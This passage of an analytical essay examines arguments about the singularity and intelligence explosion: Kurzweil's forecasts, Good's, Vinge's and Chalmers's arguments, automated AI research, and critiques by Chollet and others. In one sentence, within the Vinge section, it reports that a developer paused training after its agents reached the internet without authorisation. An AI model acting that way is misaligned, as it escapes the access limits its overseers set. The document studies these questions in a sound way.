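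These numbers are also about computing power, and it is unclear what a millionfold increase in intelligence would mean. A computer a million times faster can finish a year's calculation in about half a minute, but it may still give the same answer.

Kurzweil thinks the merger has already begun, because he considers it arbitrary whether a computer is inside the skull or in a pocket. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argues that AI "did not come from Mars" and that expanding how we think is the definition of being human. He has a professional interest in the idea, since according to the article he advises Subsense, a company developing connections between brains and computers. The philosopher Susan Schneider counters in the same article that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be the one who chose to be enhanced, and that the original person may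 have ended their life without knowing it.

Part of Kurzweil's confidence comes from how he uses the word "human". He writes that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. If machines count as human, AI can't outpace humanity by definition, even if it outpaces people with ordinary brains. He expects people who decline enhancement to have superhuman intelligences as devoted servants, but those people would still fall behind AI.

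The brain could also become a bottleneck. By Kurzweil's figures, signals in machines can travel at least three million times as fast as signals in nerves. If the machine part of a merged mind thinks at close to that speed, it must either wait for the biological part or decide without it. Waiting would waste most of the gain, and deciding without it would leave the biological person behind, much as Theodore is left behind at the end of *Her*, even though the faster mind would be connected to the person's own brain.

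### A date for Samantha

Kurzweil (2013), in *Our personal AI companions of the future*, praises *Her* for making a lovable AI believable. He would date the film's flat-panel displays to 2014, the rude video-game character in Theodore's flat to around 2020, and Samantha to 2029. He finds it unrealistic that she has no body, because by then it would be trivial to project an image of one into Theodore's eyes. He also recognises the idea of reviving Alan Watts, since he has long written about building copies of dead people from their writings and other people's memories.

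Kurzweil's main technical complaint is that Samantha grows too fast. Under his law of accelerating returns, a human-level AI in 2029 would roughly double in capability each year. He thinks the film's events take about a year or less, yet by the end Samantha talks of infinite spaces between the words. He also sees no reason for the AIs to leave, and expects humans to avoid being left behind like Theodore by merging with AI.

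The mismatch shows in the number of conversations Samantha holds at once, which reaches 8,316 in the film. If she started with one, reaching that number would take about 13 doublings, or 13 years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year. To reach it within a year, she would have to double the number every four weeks.

This calculation measures capacity and is of little use for judging depth of thought. A chatbot's owner can raise the number of conversations from one to 8,316 in an afternoon by renting more computers, without making any of the copies cleverer. Today's commercial chatbots already serve far more people than that at once. Samantha's ability to hold thousands of conversations is therefore not evidence that she has outgrown Theodore. Her post-verbal talks with Watts would be better evidence, but nobody can measure them in doublings.

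It is also odd that Kurzweil insists on one doubling a year even after AI reaches the human level. In his own books, machines at that level begin to redesign themselves, and scientists who are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster make a century of progress in an hour. But he thinks this self-improvement will keep progress on the same curve once humans can no longer keep up, whereas I. J. Good thought it would start a much steeper one. Samantha's pace would be less surprising on Good's view.

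### S-curves and the missing knee

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies how technologies grow and decline, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006 and argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long. Growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil thinks technology has reached what he calls the knee of the curve, where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. Modis replied that if the curve is S-shaped, a quantity at that point can grow only about another hundredfold.

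He also objected that an exponential curve has no knee. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph seems to turn upwards around year seven, but a twenty-year graph looks flat there and seems to turn upwards around year seventeen. The apparent bend depends on where the graph ends. Kurzweil can reasonably answer that by "knee" he means the moment when people notice the growth, but that moment depends on the observers, so it cannot show that anything is about to explode.

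His answer on S-curves is stronger. He agrees that every single technology levels off, but says that a new one takes over, as happened at least four times in computing. He accepts that matter and energy set limits, but thinks those limits are too distant to affect progress this century. The succession of technologies explains why people who predicted an end to progress in computing were wrong several times. It doesn't show that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth runs out, and a chain of S-curves could itself level off. In his own parable of exponential growth, lily pads that cover less than 1 per cent of a lake fill it after seven more doublings, and then they have no room left to grow.

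Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, shared the suspicion that Kurzweil was mistaking S-curves for exponentials. He had also wondered whether our brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. Kurzweil quotes this remark and replies that scientists have already modelled parts of the brain. Hofstadter has since changed his mind about how near human-level AI is, and said in a 2023 interview that recent AI systems had overturned his beliefs, that machines might soon eclipse humans, and that the prospect terrified him. This counts in favour of Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but it is not evidence about whether the curve levels off afterwards.

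### The milestone chart

The most disputed chart in *The Singularity Is Near* shows milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each milestone, Kurzweil plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. The first gap, from the origin of life to cells, is two billion years, while the gap from the personal computer to the web is 14 years. With both scales logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

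Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected in 2006 that such a chart would show a singularity approaching at whatever date someone drew it. This is partly because an event from ten years ago cannot have been followed by a gap of more than ten years, so recent events must have short gaps. If a historian lists events from about 1,000, 100, 10 and one year ago, the gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years form a neat downward line. A list made the same way in 1500 would have produced the same line.

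In 2009 the biologist PZ Myers attacked the choice of milestones. The chart counts the appearance of all mammals as one event, the personal computer as another, and the telephone, electricity and radio together as a third. Dividing up history differently could produce almost any curve. People also know recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, which makes the recent past look crowded.

Kurzweil had already replied to this kind of criticism in his book. He combined fifteen lists of important events, from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he produced the trend by picking convenient events. But the lists are not independent. He acknowledges that they share many events, and two of the fifteen are by Modis. The lists also all date from roughly the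 same time, so a bias towards the recent past would affect every one, and adding more lists from that time would not remove it.

Modis also grouped events from these lists into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil uses in another chart. Modis concluded from the same milestones that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon fall. The price-performance of computing is better evidence for accelerating returns than any of these charts, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to decide which inventions were important.

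### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They accepted that computers would get faster, but argued that people would need a scientific understanding of human thought before they could write software with human-level intelligence. That understanding, they said, does not grow exponentially. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

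Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He wrote that the part of the genome that describes the brain compresses to only about 25 million bytes, so the brain's basic design must be much simpler than the finished organ, which repeats the same patterns many times. He also denied that software was standing still, citing a planning problem that computers could solve about 43 million times faster than fifteen years earlier. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better methods for a factor of roughly 43,000.

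The planning example is evidence against the claim that only hardware improves, but a faster method for solving a well-defined problem does not explain how thought works. Myers had already attacked the genome argument in 2010, pointing out that a genome is not a blueprint. A brain develops through interactions among cells and with the world, and the genome does not describe those interactions. Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome only to estimate how complex the brain's design is, not to derive a brain from it.

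Since then, language models have acquired many human abilities, although neuroscientists still have no full theory of how people think. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to treat such a theory as a condition for this much progress. Kurzweil was also wrong to expect brain research to supply most of the software, so his date has held up better than his reason for it. Limited knowledge of the brain may still slow the merger, since surgeons can't connect a cortex to the cloud without knowing in some detail what the cortex is doing.

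### How his predictions have fared

The figure most often quoted for Kurzweil's accuracy is his own claim, reported by RIA Novosti, that 86 per cent of his forecasts come true. It comes from a review he published in 2010, in which he counted 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, had volunteers grade a similar set of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They judged about as many true as false and were undecided on the rest. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false. The volunteers had to interpret some vague statements and were not a random sample of experts, but their reputations did not depend on the result.

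His hardware predictions were too early, though not absurdly so. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for the human brain by 2010. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers, reached about an eighth of that speed in 2010, and a machine on the list exceeded his estimate in 2013. He gave both 2020 and 2023 as dates when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022, or somewhat over $900 in 2001 money, could do about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second and eight times as many low-precision ones. Even the low-precision speed is only about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain.

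Kurzweil's 2029 prediction looks much better now than it did to most experts when he first made it in 1999. He recalls that those who attended a Stanford conference about it thought human-level AI would take a hundred years. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of cases. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a harder Turing test by 2029, in which each judge has two hours with each candidate.

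Kurzweil's predictions about biology and nanotechnology have been less accurate. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019, but the American figure that year was about 79. In 2005 he expected drugs within five to ten years that would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. The obesity drugs that arrived later work largely by making people want to eat less. He also expected a detailed understanding of every region of the human brain within two decades, but in 2024 neuroscientists still considered a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain a major advance. He now tells MIT News that by roughly 2032 medical progress will give people back a year of life for every year they live. The merger depends on the same fields because it needs nanobots that work safely inside a living brain. His record therefore gives less support to his 2045 forecast than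 to his 2029 one.

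## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Kurzweil derives his dates from an exponential trend, whereas I. J. Good's argument rests only on the claim that a clever enough machine could design better machines. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that thinking machines would soon surpass people to a remark by Turing in 1951, and the idea of an intelligence explosion to something Good wrote in 1959.

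### Good's last invention

In an early version of the argument, Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the cost, one with that of a baby. For a little more money, people could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

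*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) condenses the argument to a few lines. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

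Good's definition doesn't by itself guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build. It designs better than they do, so it can design a second machine better than itself, if a better one is possible. But the definition compares machines only with people, so it doesn't guarantee that the second machine will be a better designer than the first. An explosion requires that improvement at every later step. The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large teams build computers, and a machine that designs better than any individual might still design worse than several thousand people working together.

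Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd, since a machine that honestly explained how to control it would already be largely under control. It also applies to the ending of *Her*. Samantha is never hostile, but she isn't people's last invention, because they have to do their own inventing again once she has gone.

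Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge's four routes and his deadline

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, which is Good's route. A large computer network and its users could "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. Interfaces could tie people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that improving people would be much easier than building pure AI, because nobody would first have to work out what a mind is.

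Four routes make the outcome more likely than one does, but three of them depend largely on better computer hardware, so those three could fail together. Vinge also based his date on the hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

He also described how the forecast might fail. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, machines might still be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. There would be some very powerful computers, but they would never become conscious, and perhaps a golden age that was also the end of progress.

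Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He expected progress to continue even if every government was terrified of the result.

This is a good argument against a ban in one country. It is weaker against an agreement whose members can check on one another, and it assumes that rivals want the machine more than they fear it. The economist Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, partly accepts it. He thinks a sufficiently frightened society could slow AI down but not halt it, and that halving the pace might only delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. At least one developer has stopped for a while. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that OpenAI paused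 training of its most capable models after its agents reached the internet without authorisation. Vinge's question is how long a company would keep up such a pause while its competitors carried on.

### Chalmers's numbered version

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the argument to say exactly which part they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides artificial intelligence into three levels. What he simply calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his name for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In slightly simplified form, his argument runs:

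1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers wars, bans and other things that might stop the process. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers commits himself to much less than Kurzweil does with his dated predictions. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

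He supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to imitate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious. He also lists machine learning as a route to such a machine, and the language models it has since produced have made the premise easier to believe.

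The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible, because someone can nearly always improve them.

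Chalmers argues that extending the method takes AI past the human level almost by definition. This doesn't follow for a system that learns by imitating people, because its gains could shrink as it nears their level, even if developers improve it steadily for years. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this problem by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold in those fields than in ones where nobody can check an answer quickly.

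### The premise that carries the weight

The third premise repeats Good's argument and adds the step he left out. Chalmers calls this step the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than any that people could design, so the new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and every later one. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started, though it is unclear exactly what that means.

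What it means depends on the scale. A quantity that goes 10, 100, 1,000 grows tenfold at each step, but its logarithm goes 1, 2, 3 and grows by a smaller proportion each time. An argument that works on one scale can fail on another, so Chalmers has to require a scale that fits our ordinary sense of who is more intelligent. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If programming ability exploded but the ability to do science or make peace did not improve with it, the explosion would be much less interesting.

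His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a little extra talent can matter a great deal, but not that the gain passes undiminished from each generation of designers to the next. The example also relies on one of the most successful designers in history.

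In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his premises already require every improvement to be at least a certain size. That keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines would meet the requirement. The philosopher David Thorstad has since addressed the thesis directly. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique lists the thesis as one of two key supports for the singularity hypothesis and reports that he finds neither particularly strong.

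The best test in Chalmers's reply came from a teacher in one of his audiences, who applied the thesis to teaching. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The wording closely follows Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains limit what they can learn. A defender of Good has to explain why designing machines is different. The obvious answer is that an engineer can replace a machine's hardware, but a teacher cannot replace a pupil's brain.

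### Why smarter does not mean ever faster

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not specify how long each generation takes. The table shows four hypothetical series of machines. In each, the first generation takes two years and is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and every later machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it.

| Later generations | Time until the machines are 100 times as intelligent as the first makers |
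|---|---|
| Gain 10% each, and take half as long as the one before | Just under 4 years |
| Gain 10% each, and take 2 years each | 98 years |
| Gain 10% each, and take 10% longer than the one before | About 2,100 years |
| Gain half as much as the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on) | Never; they level off about 21% above the makers |

All four series involve recursive self-improvement, but only the first is an intelligence explosion. The second is ordinary exponential growth, and slower than the computer industry has achieved. In the third, rising difficulty exactly offsets the designers' rising ability, so intelligence grows linearly over time. Good's argument alone gives no reason to prefer one series over another.

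The first row comes from Chalmers, who distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines get cleverer, from what he calls a speed explosion, in which they only run faster. He took the second idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. If the designers themselves run on the computers they speed up, each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and the first row combines them.

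In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) also separates the size of each improvement from the time each round takes. He shows that if every round takes a fixed time, the growth curve cannot become vertical, as a singularity in the strict mathematical sense requires, however quickly the improvements grow. It can become vertical if the time per round shrinks towards zero, even when each round adds only the same fixed amount.

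Chalmers expects short rounds because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. This could make every round shorter than a human one, but each round would be shorter than the last only if the hardware or the software kept speeding up.

### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. For example, a war would be a defeater if it destroyed the factories of an AI+ that could design something better. But if AI+ couldn't design anything better, the third premise would be false.

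Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as disasters or a shortage of energy or money, and others are motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or forbid it. AI+ might itself decline to build a successor, because it was designed to be reluctant or because it concluded that a more intelligent rival was not in its interest. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop the process, although he finds it far from obvious that it would stop at all. When he discussed a government ban at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not impose one, since a foreign power might then build AI+ first. Vinge had reasoned the same way.

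The qualification makes the argument harder to refute but less useful as a forecast. For example, a worldwide treaty that kept AI at its present level for two centuries would not contradict Chalmers. But a single willing builder might be enough to start the process. Chalmers thinks an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ greatly valued creating something greater, whereas other systems might obstruct a later one.

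### Many researchers instead of one genius

In the current form of the argument, AI can start an intelligence explosion by automating AI research alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. AI doesn't have to automate every job or beat everyone at everything, as Good's machine does, and the automated researchers don't have to be geniuses if there are enough of them. This answers the objection that teams rather than individuals design machines, because the AI would be a team too.

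The fullest recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan. They ask whether automated research could squeeze years of advances into months or less, and they concentrate on the software loop because it is the fastest.

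AI systems that get better and faster at research act as a larger research workforce, which produces better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies, such as computer chips, had such loops too, but they think AI differs in how much of the work the machines do. An engineer with a better design tool still has to do the engineering, but a system that replaces the engineer speeds up the whole job. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers of AI companies see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in today's tools, while others see something closer to the replacement of paper by spreadsheets.

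Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about tenfold in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

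The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models would be used, leaving none for paying customers. Even at a tenth of the lowest figure, the workforce would be far larger than any company's present staff. The bigger uncertainty is how much 20 million researchers could achieve, since many would duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be solved until earlier ones are.

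If software kept improving at its present rate, the AI workforce would also grow quickly without new chips. The cost of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers in between eight months and a little over two years. Software alone would take longer, because part of the fall came from cheaper hardware. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

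### How fast, and what the authors concede

Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. An r of 1 yields steady exponential growth and roughly matches Chalmers's proportionality thesis with a fixed time for each generation. An explosion needs an r above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research.

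In their example, software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. With the average of the three estimates, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks.

The example is the same kind as the first row of the table and has the same weakness. Its equations allow infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, so the headline figure comes from a point only two months before they give an impossible answer. The authors say that the equations break down in this limit, and that economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year. The ninth doubling would also have to take about two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers can improve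 an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but the paper does not settle how much this would help.

The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, where progress would fade. The figures come from years in which companies were also buying far more compute, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true value lower. Other omissions would make it higher. Most estimates, for example, ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run. The calculation also assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. The paper calls this assumption potentially questionable when the improvement produces cleverer researchers instead of more of them, and it closely resembles the assumption that Chalmers could not prove.

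Other limits could apply even if r is high. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody yet knows whether they must. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and the authors have no data on which ones or how much they would matter. The authors also accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it became superhuman in general.

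They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence. They think the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. This conclusion is modest compared with the paper's alarming policy proposals, but the proposals rest on the size of the stakes as much as on the odds. Clark (2026), who co-wrote the paper, gave odds for part of the path in *Automating AI Research*, putting the chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more.

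### Patel's fifty-fold week

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, looks at one automated researcher instead of the whole workforce. He says today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed and don't stop for nights and weekends, so each would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. Working at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of a week would actually produce 42 times as much as a human does in a 40-hour week. His figure is right if the human does about 34 hours of real work, which is believable.

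The September paper's figure of 20 million researchers is already measured in human working days, so multiplying it by this number would count the copies' speed twice. At Patel's speed, a copy running round the clock does as much work each day as a human does in 30 eight-hour days, so about 670,000 copies would match the 20 million researchers.

Extra speed also helps only with the thinking and coding parts of research. Suppose a human researcher spends half of each project waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that does the other half 50 times as fast, but waits just as long for experiments, finishes the project in 51 per cent of the time, or about twice as fast overall. Running many projects side by side uses the waiting time better, but each experiment needs chips.

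Vinge had a deeper doubt about speed, suggesting that a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. Chalmers is more impressed by speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and reckons it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The two examples are compatible because Chalmers starts with geniuses rather than a dog. Speed multiplies whatever insight a researcher already has, so Patel's argument depends on AIs being as good as the best humans at research, as he says.

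He expects them to become that good because AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. He thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help in AI research as they do in mathematics, and that researchers can check its results just as they can check a proof. The comparison is fair for small experiments, where a program can measure within hours whether a change improved a model. It is much less fair for an idea that helps only in the largest models, because testing it could take months and most of a company's chips.

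## Can a mind make itself smarter? Objections to the idea of self-improving intelligence

Good's argument assumes that a machine can have more or less intelligence, as it can with memory, and that a machine with enough intelligence could design a better one. Some critics reject these assumptions. If they are right, even free chips and unlimited research funding would not produce an intelligence explosion, because a mind is not the kind of thing that can improve itself in this way.

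### Intelligence fitted to its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in November 2017. Nine days later, Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argued that every known intelligence is specialised, whether for living as an octopus or, like the AI of 2017, for single tasks such as playing Go. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because the brain is already adapted to having hands and a mouth. He also argued that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. If intelligence depends on its fit to a body, an upbringing and a set of problems, improving only the brain will achieve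 little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does little for a factory's output.

He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin flips. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is one half before any flips and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The table compares three ways of guessing the next flip by how often each is right in the long run.

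| Method | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Guess whichever side Laplace's rule makes likelier | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Do the same, but also look for repeating patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

No method has an advantage with the fair coin, and the theorem describes a world where everything is like that. In a world with patterns, one method can be more general than another. Humans are more general than octopuses in this sense, because they can drive cars, fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, none of which their ancestors had to do.

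Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself and far surpassed human players within three days. He saw no reason why a later system could not learn scientific reasoning in a similar way. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, while a machine studying a disease has to wait for cells to grow. Chollet was wrong to say that general intelligence does not exist, but he was right that a mind needs experience of the world, so it will improve slowly where that experience comes slowly.

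### Individuals and civilisations

Chollet's other main argument is that an AI will be no more able than a person to design something greater than itself. No person has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If superhuman AI arrives, he wrote, civilisation as a whole will have created it, through countless people and their books, computers and science. Each AI will then be one contributor among many, as each person is.

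The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay in The New Yorker in March 2021. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, mostly agrees with him that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

The history is right, but the conclusion also requires that no single system can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs have already disproved that as a general rule. Yudkowsky also suggests that human brains combine inefficiently, citing a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum. But chess suits a single mind unusually well. No one person could make a computer chip, which requires a factory and knowledge of chemistry, optics and many other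 fields.

Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets would show that humans can't reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from human geniuses, but it doesn't show how much a far larger mind could do.

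A simpler reply is that communities, not individuals, do design minds, but copies of an AI could form a research community too, like Aschenbrenner's automated researchers. Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether people pictured a hundred agents or one. In *Her*, Samantha writes her upgrade with a group of other systems. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss the same mistake. They would also depend on chips from factories that people run.

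Language models support Chollet's view of where ability comes from, since they acquired most of their knowledge from human writing. But this dependence slows them less than his argument suggests. A human researcher needs more than twenty years to absorb a small part of human knowledge, while a model absorbs far more in months of training, and every copy of the model starts with all of that knowledge.

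Chollet went further and claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but had only ordinary computers to experiment on, progress might be 50 times as fast. In *François Chollet*, an interview on the AI Podcast, Chollet accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. He expects no explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. On this view, the dispute is about how much speed remains after the bottlenecks, which researchers can try to measure.

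### Working on one's own mind

Chiang also argued that a very intelligent person cannot simply make themselves more intelligent, so we have no reason to assume that a very intelligent program could. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examines its hidden assumptions.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, made a related distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving one's own intelligence. Machine learning had greatly improved speech recognition, for example, but the better speech recognisers had not improved machine learning. Researchers had made those improvements with their own intelligence. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than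 at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

However, people face limits that a program does not. Nobody can rewire their own neurons, save a copy of their brain before an operation, or try out ten thousand variants of themselves and keep the best. A person's failure to become a genius may therefore reflect a lack of access to their own brain more than a general law about minds. But access alone is not enough, because a surgeon who could change any connection in a patient's brain would still not know which changes would make the patient more intelligent.

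There may also be a limit on how well any system can understand itself, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Even the simplest system capable of improving itself might be too complex to understand itself, and each improvement might make it harder to understand. A complete simulation of itself would also fill its memory, leaving no room to record the result. Yampolskiy called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

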